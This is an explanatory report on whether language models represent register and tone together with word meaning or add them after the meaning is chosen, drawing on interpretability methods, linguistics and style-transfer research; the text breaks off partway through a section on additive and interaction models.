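# Is tone part of word meaning in language models, or added after the meaning is chosen?

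## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know about language models to follow it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by predicting one word after another, and often several words would do. "Their child starts school on Monday", "Their kid starts school on Monday" and "Their offspring starts school on Monday" are true in the same circumstances, but *kid* is casual, *child* is neutral, and *offspring* sounds scientific or humorous. The model's choice of word therefore determines both whom the sentence is about and how formal it sounds. The question is where in the model the difference between the three sentences lies.

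The question belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Answering it requires looking inside the network, because a network that settled the meaning first and adjusted the wording afterwards could produce exactly the same sentence as one that never separated the two. To follow the question, a reader needs a little linguistics and a rough idea of how language models work.

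### Register, tone, style and denotation

The *denotation* of a word is what it refers to, or what it contributes to the truth of a sentence, apart from its tone. Words with almost the same denotation are *near-synonyms*. *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (Edmonds and Hirst, 2002) argues that near-synonyms are common, but that absolute synonyms, which a writer could swap in any context with no effect, are rare if they exist. Some near-synonyms differ slightly in denotation. For example, a forest is usually bigger and wilder than a wood. This report is mainly about other kinds of difference, such as tone.

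*Register* is the way language varies with the situation in which it is used, and it can be formal, casual or technical, for example. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, its common words and structures, and the function that connects the two. Conversation has far more uses of *I*, *you* and questions than news reports do, because people in a conversation are talking to each other, while the writer of a news report addresses nobody in particular. Register therefore covers much more than vocabulary, but it also shows up in single words. Edmonds and Hirst give the series *pissed*, *drunk*, *inebriated*, which describe the same condition but run from informal to formal.

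*Tone* is the attitude or feeling that wording conveys towards the subject or the reader, such as warmth, irony or curtness. A speaker might call the same person *skinny* to disparage them, *thin* to describe them neutrally, or *slim* to compliment them. *Skinny* and *slim* are both everyday words, so tone can change with little change in register, the level of formality.

*Style* is a broad term for how something is said, including register, tone and an author's habits. Linguists often use it more narrowly. Biber and Conrad, for example, reserve it for the aesthetic preferences of particular authors or periods. Yang and Carpuat point out in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) that language technology uses the term loosely. The field counts both formality and sentiment as styles, although formality is closer to register and sentiment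 is arguably a matter of content. An experiment that changes "style" by turning a positive review into a negative one also changes what the review claims, so we can learn little from it about the difference between *kid* and *child*.

The first of two views, the *surface-filter view*, is that a model selects content first and applies register in a later, separate step. The word *kid* would start out as something like "young person, theirs" and gain its casual tone in that later step.

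According to the *joint view*, a model learns register and word meaning as part of the same representation. The casualness of *kid* would then come with its meaning, and the model would not add it in a separate step.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) invite readers to picture style as a lightweight "filter" over unchanged content. They offer the image as an aid to intuition about text and don't use it to make a claim about the order of events inside a network.

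### How a transformer produces a word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. The program first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has learned a long list of numbers, called the token's *embedding*. A list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Most of what follows is about arrows in that space.

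The embedding enters at the bottom of the stack, one vector per position in the text. Each layer then computes something from what it finds and adds the result. In the notation that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues use in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $F_\ell$ is the computation of that layer. It has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block works on the vector at one position by itself. Attention is the only route by which a chatty opening sentence can influence a word choice three lines later.

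The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Layers add to it and never replace it, so the vector at the top is a plain sum of the embedding and everything the layers contributed:

$$h_L = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta h_\ell$$

Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and hence 80 such contributions.

In the last step, the model rescales the top vector to get $\tilde h$ and multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token $w$ a score, the dot product $\tilde h \cdot u_w$, where $u_w$ is the column for $w$. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and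 starts again.

This last step allows a precise statement of what the choice between *kid* and *child* amounts to. If both words are single tokens, dividing one probability by the other cancels the total, and

$$\log \frac{P(\text{kid})}{P(\text{child})} = \tilde h \cdot (u_{\text{kid}} - u_{\text{child}})$$

The relative probability of the two words depends only on how far the model's final vector points along a single direction, the difference between the two words' columns in the unembedding. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about how the vector comes to point that way.

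Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can also split the preference into contributions from each layer. In direct logit attribution, a technique described by Van Duijn and colleagues, the researcher passes one layer's contribution through the unembedding by itself and sees which words' scores it raises. This identifies the layer that made the decisive contribution, but not the earlier layers whose output that layer depended on. That is a serious gap for a question about what comes first.

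### Features, and how a sparse autoencoder finds them

A network's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes, including those in the residual stream. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more properties than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving each property its own direction, almost perpendicular to the others, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The properties then interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few are present at once.

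A *feature* is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the text. One feature might represent that the text is about the Byzantine Empire. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about whether casualness has its own feature or is represented only in combination with particular meanings.

To find features without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

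$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad c = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The right-hand part is the encoder. It turns $x$ into a much longer list $c$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The left-hand part is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, the matching entry of $c$ is how strongly that feature is active, and adding up the active ones gives $\hat x$, an approximate copy of the original vector. Training minimises

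$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Another common version drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $c$, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for.

The features in the dictionary come without labels. To label one, someone has to look at the passages that activate it and describe what they have in common. There are far too many features for people to do this, so another language model usually does it. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) took 36,864 features from an SAE for SmolLM2, a small open model, and collected the 16 contexts in which each feature was most active. They then asked GPT5-mini for a short description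 of each feature that "captures the meaning of the neuron".

That procedure is sensible, but the request is for a meaning, so if every passage behind a feature labeled "children" also happened to be chatty, the label might well leave out the chattiness. Labels do sometimes include an attitude. For example, Peng and colleagues list a feature from an SAE for speeches in Congress whose label, "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", includes both a subject and a complaint.

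SAEs also miss some of the information in a model's activations. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations in which SAEs did no better than simpler methods at detecting a property the researchers already had in mind. In one, which covered 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, a classifier using SAE features did not beat one using the raw activations. They attribute this to the copy $\hat x$, which cannot contain more information than the original and usually contains less. So if a dictionary has no register feature, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

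### Four research tools

The techniques below all need access to a model's activations, so researchers outside the companies that build the largest models have to work with models whose weights are public. Most of the direct evidence on register comes from small models.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or direction that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for formality, a researcher runs formal and informal sentences through the model, records the activation vector $h$ at some layer for each, and fits a direction $w$ and a threshold so that $w \cdot h$ is above the threshold for formal sentences and below it for informal ones. If the rule also works on sentences that weren't used to fit it, formality is readable at that layer. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to tell pairs of emotions apart in the activations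 of Llama-3-70B.

A layer may contain information that plays no part in the model's prediction, so a probe that detects the information cannot establish that the model uses it. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap. For example, a probe could detect formality at layer 20 even if no later layer used that information.

**Steering.** To get at causes, researchers intervene. *Steering* means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text, to push the output towards some property:

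$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar h_{\text{formal}} - \bar h_{\text{informal}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{formal}}$ is the average activation over a set of formal texts and $\bar h_{\text{informal}}$ is the average over a set of informal ones. Subtracting one from the other removes what the two sets have in common. The number $\alpha$ sets how hard to push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards the informal side. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) first rescales $v$ to length one, so that $\alpha$ alone fixes the size of the push. The choice of texts matters a great deal, because if the formal texts are contracts and the informal ones are party invitations, $v$ will point towards law as well as formality.

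Diallo and colleagues used nearly the same method for emotions, on a variant of the open model Llama-3-8B, and collected more than 7,000 ratings of the results from 190 people. Moderate pushes made the intended emotion stronger and left the text comprehensible. The effect was large for disgust and fear and tiny for surprise. So a direction computed from averages can change the tone that human readers perceive, but it may also change other things. When *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) tested pushes towards formal and informal wording in nine languages, about a tenth of the completions switched out of the intended language, mostly into English.

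**Activation patching.** Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another, to see which of them are responsible for a difference in output. It stays closer to the model's ordinary operation than a steering vector, which may drive the model into states it would never reach by itself. In the textbook example from van Duijn and colleagues, the model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". Copying one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shows whether that component is enough to make the model output "Paris" again.

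For register, the two runs could be a text message and a letter to a headteacher, both ending in "we are so proud of our". Suppose the model gives *kid* a probability of 0.40 in the message and 0.05 in the letter. The researcher copies one activation from the message run into the letter run, and the probability of *kid* in the letter rises to 0.33. The standard score is the share of the gap that the copy restores:

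$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{letter}}}{P_{\text{message}} - P_{\text{letter}}} = \frac{0.33 - 0.05}{0.40 - 0.05} = 0.8$$

A score near 1 means that the copied piece is enough to carry the difference. Copying the entire final vector would always score 1, which is uninformative, so researchers look at how early in the stack the effect appears and how small a piece can produce it. A full search takes a lot of compute because it needs an extra run of the model for every component, so researchers often use a faster approximation first and then confirm the promising cases.

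**Reading through the unembedding.** The unembedding turns the model's final vector into scores for words, but researchers can also apply it to other vectors. Applying it to the residual stream at a middle layer is called the *logit lens*. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains the result as the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything.

Applying the same multiplication to a single feature's direction gives a list of the words that the feature promotes. A list that began *child, kid, toddler, infant* would suggest that the feature represents the meaning "child" in any register. One that began *kid, gonna, yeah, stuff* would suggest that it represents informal register across words with different meanings. If *kid, kiddo, kids* came at the top and *child* was far down, that would suggest the feature represents both the meaning and the register.

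Such lists show only a feature's direct effect on the output, so a feature that works by influencing later layers may promote nothing recognisable. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the logit lens often produces gibberish in early layers, where the stream is not yet in a format that the unembedding can decode. A refinement called the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer and recovers more than the logit lens does.

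### Why the answer matters

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a personality, such as Professional, Friendly or Cynical, and assures them that the choice does not change what the system can do. That promise should be fairly easy to keep if the model handles register and tone in a separate step, but if they share a representation with meaning, changing one may disturb the other. Training for tone can have side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that five models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that training for a playful "Nerdy" personality happened to reward metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and that these words also became more frequent in answers without that personality, by nearly the same proportion.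 Retraining changes a great deal in a model at once, so neither case shows where tone sits inside it.

The answer also matters to anyone who relies on feature labels. Suppose a feature is labeled "thin person" and is active on *skinny* but hardly ever on *slim*. An engineer who turned it up to get more description of someone's build would also get more contempt, and couldn't have predicted that from the label.

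## Can register be separated from meaning in language itself?

Long before language models existed, philosophers and linguists disagreed about whether the contempt in a word like *skinny* is part of its meaning. The surface-filter view and the joint view both have precursors in that debate. The debate helps to show which differences between words might be removable without changing the content. It cannot settle what happens inside a neural network, because a theoretical distinction between tone and content need not correspond to two separate steps in the network's computation.

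### Frege on colouring

The German logician Gottlob Frege made the classic case for separation. In *Sense and Reference* (1948), the English translation of his 1892 essay, he distinguishes what an expression refers to from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet, but someone who doesn't know this could believe a claim about one and reject it about the other, so the two expressions differ in sense.

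For Frege, two expressions can differ in what they refer to, only in sense, or only in the images and feelings they call up in people. The third difference is the shallowest, and it includes the "coloring and shading" that poets give to the sense. He thinks a translation should differ from its original only in this third way, so a translator could lose all the colouring of a text and still keep the thought.

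Sander (2019) discusses Frege's best-known example, from an 1897 manuscript on logic, in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*. According to Frege, "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought. As Sander reads him, colouring makes no difference to what a speaker asserts, whether it is true, or what follows from it. This suggests testing whether swapping the words could make a true sentence false. If "Their child starts school on Monday" is true, it remains true when *kid* replaces *child*.

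Sander agrees with earlier scholars that register is a prime example of colouring, as in *dead* and *deceased* or *sweat* and *perspiration*, although he doubts that Frege ever discusses a pair that differs in register alone. He adds that colouring does not always communicate something. A French speaker who says the informal *tu* to an old friend is following a social rule, without telling the friend anything new about their relationship, whereas someone who says *cur* always expresses dislike. In the terms used here, *cur* is an example of tone and *tu* of register, so the two may need different treatment.

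Frege's examples don't separate tone from meaning as cleanly as his theory does. He says that *cur* makes the hearer imagine a rather unkempt dog, which comes close to describing the animal. He also thinks a poet can swap *walk*, *stroll* and *saunter* without altering the thought, but in English at least, a man who walks to the station when he is late for his train is not strolling. Reports of belief raise a further problem. Sander notes that a person can have a belief about dogs without having one about curs, so "She believes that dogs are adorable" could apparently be true while "She believes that curs are adorable" was false. Sander leaves that puzzle open.

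### Different ways of saying the same thing

William Labov, one of the founders of sociolinguistics, made a similar assumption in his studies of American speech. His basic unit, the *sociolinguistic variable*, is a set of forms that are true in exactly the same situations but differ in social or stylistic significance. For example, New Yorkers may pronounce or drop the *r* in *fourth floor*. Labov found that pronunciation of *r* went with social class and that people spoke more formally when they paid more attention to their speech, as Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues recount in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*. If the forms mean the same, a researcher can count how often people use each one and attribute the difference to the speaker or the situation.

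Comparing variants that have the same meaning works well for sounds. An *r* means nothing by itself, so dropping it does not change the sentence's literal meaning. In the late 1970s Beatriz Lavandera objected that the method does not carry over to grammar and vocabulary, where each variant has a meaning of its own. Labov and Judith Weiner had studied the choice between sentences like "They broke into the shop" and "The shop was broken into". Both are true if there was a burglary, but only the first mentions the burglars. Lavandera proposed comparing such forms by the function they share in conversation, instead of requiring them to have the same meaning.

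Romaine (1981) was harsher. In *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, a reply to both Lavandera and Labov, she called the extension to syntax premature and the idea of syntactic variation behind it incoherent. Chalcraft, in *Syntactic variation and synonymy*, reports that linguists still argue over what kind of sameness counts, and that many theories allow no difference in form without some difference in meaning. Sankoff (1994), in *Social Interest, Linguistic Indifférence*, traces the problem to what a speaker intends to communicate when choosing between forms. On that approach, two forms could be equivalent for a speaker in one conversation without being equivalent in the language as a whole.

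*Kid* and *child* are words, so Lavandera's objection applies to them too. People say that a nineteen-year-old recruit is "just a kid", but they probably wouldn't call him a child. The two words match so well in the sentence about starting school partly because the sentence makes the age clear. An experiment that uses them needs sentences that also make the age clear.

### Register as a choice of meanings

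The linguist Michael Halliday held that a register is a selection of meanings that people typically express in a given type of situation, and that the typical words and grammar follow from those meanings. He described situations by their *field* (what is going on), *tenor* (who is taking part and their relationship) and *mode* (the role of language, such as whether it is spoken or written). For example, a recipe is mostly quantities and instructions, but a friend explaining the same dish over the phone might also complain about the oven and ask whether you have any butter. A writer turning one into the other has to change the content as well as how it sounds.

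This reverses the order in the surface-filter view by putting register before content. The situation limits what people are likely to say before they look for words.

Biber and Conrad's view that the features of a register serve a function also suggests that register can't be fully separated from meaning. Scientists often write "The samples were heated" because it doesn't matter who heated them. "We heated the samples" is more casual, but it also adds that the writers did it.

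Changing a text's register can easily alter its content, as a joke quoted by Wegmann and colleagues shows. A comic social media account described a graduate student who, on a video call with his advisor, "feels like the victim of a home invasion". Asked to rewrite this in the style of Wikipedia, GPT-5.2 wrote that the student experiences the call as an intrusion into his private living space. The rewrite is more formal, but it loses the exaggeration that made the joke, because a home invasion is a violent crime and an intrusion can be as minor as an unwanted visit.

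Halliday's claims and those of Biber and Conrad are about whole texts, though, so they still allow a narrower separation of register from meaning, in the choice of a single word. A chat between parents and a school report will mention different things about a boy, but once the speaker or writer has decided to mention him, *kid* and *child* may still be two ways of referring to him.

### Edmonds and Hirst's two steps

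The engineers who built text-generation programs before neural networks separated meaning from the words that express it. Edmonds and Hirst describe MOOSE, one such program from 1999. Its input is a graph of concepts that represents a situation, for example a person, an act of telling and an untrue statement, so the content is complete before any words are chosen. MOOSE then finds words that together cover the whole graph and passes a plan to another program, Penman, which turns it into a grammatical sentence.

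MOOSE had no way of choosing between near-synonyms. If every word needed a concept of its own, the graph would have to contain separate concepts for a lie, a fib and a falsehood, and more again for the words of other languages. Edmonds and Hirst instead group near-synonyms in a *cluster* around one shared concept, the *core denotation*. The differences between the words are stored inside the cluster, in three forms:

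- A denotational distinction records an extra idea that a word conveys, with how often, how strongly and how directly it does so. *Blunder* usually implies stupidity.
- An expressive distinction records an attitude and its target. *Blunder* is pejorative towards the person who made the mistake.
- A stylistic distinction records a degree on a general scale. *Howler* has low formality.

The stylistic entries are the simplest because they don't refer to anything in the situation. Any two words can be compared for formality, even if they aren't near-synonyms, whereas an attitude has to be directed at someone or something. Edmonds and Hirst therefore say that style belongs to the word and not to its denotation, but they add in brackets that "in a deeper sense style is certainly related to meaning".

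Their own program, I-Saurus, chooses words in two steps. Suppose the input says that John tells an untruth. The first step selects clusters that cover this content. A single cluster of verbs would lead to "John lies", while separate clusters for telling and for untruths would lead to something like "John tells a lie". The second step picks one word from each cluster, by scoring every word $w$ against a set of preferences $P$:

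$$\text{WSat}(P,w) = \sum_{p \in P} \frac{\text{Imp}(p)}{|P|}\,\text{Sat}(p,w)$$

Here $\text{Sat}(p,w)$ measures from 0 to 1 how well the word meets preference $p$, $\text{Imp}(p)$ is the importance of that preference, and $|P|$ is the number of preferences. In the worked example from Edmonds and Hirst, the program should imply that the untruth is insignificant and that John means to mislead, show disapproval of John, and be informal. The noun cluster has six candidates:

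| Word | Insignificant | Deliberate | Disapproving | Informal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fib | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| lie | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 2.13 |
| misrepresentation | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| untruth | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| prevarication | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| falsehood | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The totals are plain sums, which rank the words in the same order as the formula if all four preferences matter equally. *Fib* has the highest total, and it would still have the highest without the preference for informality (2.00, against 1.63 for *lie*), because no other candidate implies that the untruth is trivial.

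Register and nuance can also conflict. To express that John tells an alcoholic to lie, I-Saurus produces "John commands a drunk to fib" when set to prefer low formality and "John enjoins an inebriate to prevaricate" when set to prefer high formality. When Edmonds and Hirst ask for both high formality and a trivial lie, it produces "John enjoins an inebriate to fib". English has no formal word for a trivial lie, so the program uses *fib* and makes the other words formal.

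This model falls between the two views. The core denotation comes first, much as in the surface-filter view. But no later stage handles register alone, because the program weighs register in the same sum as finer points of meaning, such as whether the lie was trivial or deliberate. The order is also not strict, since the program goes back and tries another cluster if the chosen words cannot form a complete sentence. Edmonds and Hirst call the two kinds of decision "mutually constraining".

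I-Saurus was a prototype with a few clusters written by hand, and Edmonds and Hirst never evaluated it formally. For simplicity, they also assumed that the differences within a cluster are independent, though they knew this was untrue. The model is a design for a program and provides no evidence about how people or neural networks choose words. It does show that "content first" can hold for the core of a word's meaning without holding for the rest.

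### What style transfer took from this, and where it ran into trouble

Text style transfer is the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, such as turning an informal message into a formal one. The task assumes that a text's content can be separated from its style, and researchers adopted that division as a working definition. It suits engineers, who need to check that the rewritten text is still factually correct.

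Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *From Semantics to Style*, contrast two definitions of style. In the linguistic definition, content is the proposition or topic, and style is how it is expressed. Most deep-learning research uses a data-driven definition, in which style is whatever varies consistently within or between datasets, whether or not it affects meaning, so sentiment came to count as a style.

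Several early systems tried to separate style from content within the network itself. Wegmann and colleagues describe one built by John and colleagues in 2019. It was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and it compressed each sentence into a style vector and a content vector. The network was trained so that one classifier could predict the style from the style vector, while a second classifier, trained to predict the style from the content vector, would fail. The system could then change a sentence's style by keeping the content vector and replacing the style vector.

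Training of this kind keeps one particular classifier from detecting style, but a new classifier may still detect it in the vectors. Subramanian and colleagues reported in 2018 that such training did not always remove the style information. According to Yang and Carpuat, Subramanian and colleagues also found the separation unnecessary, since their models transferred several styles well with style and content still entangled.

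Style vectors also capture content, because style and content are correlated in real text. If the informal examples in a dataset are mostly about pop music and the formal ones about tax, a vector that records the topic will predict the style quite well. Systems that learn style by telling authors apart have the same problem when authors write about only one topic. Researchers have tried to prevent this by comparing texts on similar topics, or by generating close paraphrases that differ in a chosen feature of style. But Wegmann and colleagues find that few style representations score highly on tests of independence from content.

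Better data cannot remove every cause of leakage, because some words carry both register and meaning. Schoch, Du and Ji (2021), in *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, suggest that styles differ in how many such words they involve. In one dataset they measured, people rewrote informal sentences from Yahoo Answers in a formal style. On average, the two versions shared only about 45% of their distinct words. A simple classifier that saw only which words occurred could tell formal from informal about 72% of the time, compared with 81% when it also had grammar, sentence length and other features, and 50% by chance. Much of the formality in that dataset is therefore in the choice of words, although some of those words will be fillers and contractions that carry little meaning.

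Later work is more favourable to separation, within limits. Yamauchi and Aizawa used two embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors for comparison. Without changing the models, they trained a small linear layer on top for each of 20 datasets, some about sameness of meaning and some about style. The layers trained on meaning largely agreed with each other. In one model, their similarity scores correlated above 0.9 for every pair of datasets. Layers trained on a particular style recognised it much better than layers trained on anything else. Yamauchi and Aizawa conclude that style is distinct from semantics.

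However, their training examples were built to produce that distinction. Training on most of the style datasets taught a layer to place sentences with the same style but different content close together, and sentences with the same content but different styles far apart. The result is good evidence that a suitable transformation can separate style from meaning, but weaker evidence that the model already separates them without it. The result also comes from embedding models, which do not write text.

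A language model that writes text is not told to handle meaning and style separately. Wegmann and colleagues observe that neural generators often handle both implicitly, without a separate planning stage, and that predicting words requires information about style as well as meaning. A model might still learn to separate the two if that helped it predict the next word, or it might separate them only for some words. Kialy and colleagues remark that strict separation may be ill-posed.

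### Why the answer may depend on the word

In some sentences, *child* and *kid* differ in register but hardly at all in denotation. If a model ever adds register in a separate step, pairs like this should show it. *Fib* is more casual than *lie*, but it also means a less serious untruth, so a model that replaced *lie* with *fib* to sound casual would also change the claim. *Slim* and *skinny* differ in the attitude they express toward a particular person, which a general formality setting could not supply.

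Slang can even change a word's denotation. In "That song is fire", *fire* means "excellent", while in a report on a burning warehouse it means literal fire. Both uses have the same spelling and usually the same token. A filter that only made casual words more likely could not handle *fire* well, because the word is casual only in its slang meaning. Researchers studying the same model could therefore correctly find that register is separate from meaning for *child* and *kid* but inseparable from it for *fire*.

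## What would each view predict inside a model?

The surface-filter view makes two claims about a network at once. One is about geometry: casualness has a direction of its own in activation space, apart from the directions for meanings such as "young human". The other is about order: the model settles what to refer to in earlier layers and how casual to sound in later ones. The joint view rejects both claims. But a network could fit one and not the other, which leaves four possibilities:

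| | Model settles register after meaning | Model settles register with meaning, or before it |
|---|---|---|
| Register has its own direction | The surface-filter view. The residual stream first represents "young human", and a later layer adds casualness. | Casualness is a separate ingredient but is present early, perhaps because the message began with "hey". |
| Register belongs to each word's own features | The model first narrows the choice to words for a young human. A later layer then activates a feature specific to *kid*. | The joint view. The residual stream comes to represent *kid* as a unit, with its meaning and its casualness together. |

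Here, a model has "settled" a property by a given layer if the state at that layer already determines the property and later layers only preserve it.

Even if register has its own direction, the model doesn't necessarily add it after choosing the meaning. Research on translation shows why. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, studied how Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, translates single words. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the run on the second, one layer at a time. In the earliest layers, the copy made no difference, and the model answered with the Chinese word for lemon. Between about layers 12 and 16 it answered *limone*, the Italian for lemon,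 and after that *libro*, the Italian for book. The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept to name.

Yet the model represented language and concept separately. Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept from prompts in five languages and patched in the average. This made the model more likely to give the right translation, whereas it should have made translation worse if the model stored only language-specific versions of "book". Several other models behaved the same way.

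The order can also vary with the task. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". In the two ChatGPT-type models they tested, the last position first represented the relation (capital of), then the language of the answer, and then the answer itself. So part of the content came before the language, but the answer word's own content came after it.

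Choosing between Italian and Chinese resembles choosing between *kid* and *child* because both options refer to the same thing. But switching languages is a much bigger change, and a translation prompt names the language, while a model usually has to infer the register. The two studies show one way the question could turn out, but they are not evidence about register itself.

### Why the output cannot decide

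Someone who sees only a model's word choices can always describe them as content first. Sort the vocabulary so that every word $w$ belongs to one concept $c$, and write $x$ for the context and $r$ for the register. The chain rule of probability then gives

$$P(w \mid x, r) = P(c \mid x, r) \times P(w \mid c, x, r)$$

The equation is true of every probability distribution over words, including one from a network that stores *kid* as an indivisible unit. It therefore doesn't show that a model chooses a concept and then a wording, even though the first factor looks like a choice of concept and the second like a choice of wording.

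A word's probability can be calculated by starting with either the concept or the register. Suppose that in a casual chat a model completes "They left the … outside the shop" with *kid* (probability 0.3), *child* (0.1), *bike* (0.5) or *bicycle* (0.1). If we start with the concept, the probability of a word for a young human is 0.4, and *kid* accounts for three quarters of that, or 0.3. If we start with register, the probability of a casual word is 0.8, and *kid* accounts for 0.375 of that, which is also 0.3. Both calculations are exact, but neither describes how the model produces the word.

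Two networks can produce identical output even when their internal representations are very different. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, each taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. One came from an experiment in artificial evolution and the other from gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The evolved network came close to representing each aspect of the picture once and separately from the others. The network trained by gradient descent split information about a single aspect into disconnected pieces and mixed it with information about other aspects. Both networks are tiny and each produces just one picture, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of representation a language model has.

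### A worked example with three words

Imagine a model whose vectors have only two numbers. The first measures how strongly a vector points towards "young human", and the second measures formality. Give the three words these columns in the unembedding (all the numbers are invented):

$$u_{\text{child}} = (2,\ 0.5), \qquad u_{\text{kid}} = (2,\ -1), \qquad u_{\text{offspring}} = (1.8,\ 1.5)$$

Let the final state be $h = (1.5,\ s)$, where $s$ sets the register. The score of *kid* at $s=-1$ is $1.5 \times 2 + (-1)\times(-1) = 4$. Working out the other scores in the same way and applying softmax gives:

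| Word | Score at $s=-1$ | Probability | Score at $s=+1$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 2.5 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| kid | 4.0 | 0.78 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| offspring | 1.2 | 0.05 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

In this example, $s$ can change which word scores higher only because the output vectors for *kid* and *child* already differ in formality. If both words had the vector $(2, 0)$, both would score 3 whatever the value of $s$. The example otherwise looks like the surface-filter view, since the content coordinate stays at 1.5 throughout and the last layer could set $s$.

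The same holds in a model with thousands of dimensions, because the relative probability of two words depends only on the difference between their columns in the unembedding. A pure filter, one that leaves the representations of words free of register, is therefore impossible in this architecture. But finding register in the unembedding isn't evidence for the joint view, because any transformer that prefers *kid* in some contexts and *child* in others must have it there. The remaining dispute is over whether the residual stream, before the output, contains "young human" and "casual" as separate parts when the model is about to produce *kid*.

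The example also shows the limits of a filter at the last step. Moving $s$ from $-1$ to $+1$ adds 1 to the score of *child*, takes 2 from *kid* and adds 3 to *offspring*, and it would do so in any sentence. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, make the point in general. Adding a vector $v$ to the final state changes each word's score by an amount that ignores the context:

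$$(h + v)\cdot u_w = h \cdot u_w + v \cdot u_w$$

A bonus for *kid* matters only where *kid* was already a plausible next word, so it wouldn't put the word where it doesn't fit. But slang *fire* and literal *fire* would both get the same bonus.

Han and colleagues compared such fixed bonuses with a learned matrix that multiplies the state, which lets a word's bonus depend on the context. They were trying to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. The probability of a toxic continuation was about 15% with fixed bonuses and 9% with the matrix, although the fixed bonuses gave more fluent text. Toxicity involves content as well as tone, so the comparison is only weak evidence about register. Still, a filter can handle words like *fire* only if it acts early enough for later layers to combine its effect with the content, or if it depends on the content itself.

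### Additive and interaction models

Let $h(c, r)$ be the model's state at some layer when the content is $c$ and the register is $r$. In the *additive model*, the state is an average $m$ plus a part for the content and a part for the register:

$$h(c, r) = m + a_c + b_r$$

Going from casual to formal then moves the state by $b_{\text{formal}} - b_{\text{casual}}$, whatever the content. In the *interaction model* there is a further part, which depends on the combination:

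$$h(c, r) = m + a_c + b_r + i_{c,r}$$

Now suppose the move from casual to formal depends on the content, and is $(0, 2)$ for "young human" and $(1, 1)$ for "bicycle". A steering vector computed from both would be their average, $(0.5, 1.5)$. Adding this vector to a casual "young human" state would supply too little formality and also shift the content.

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, show that any set of vectors splits into these four parts, and in only one way, provided that each part after $m$ averages to zero over the contents and over the registers it depends on. With two contents and two registers, the interaction part for the formal "young human" state is

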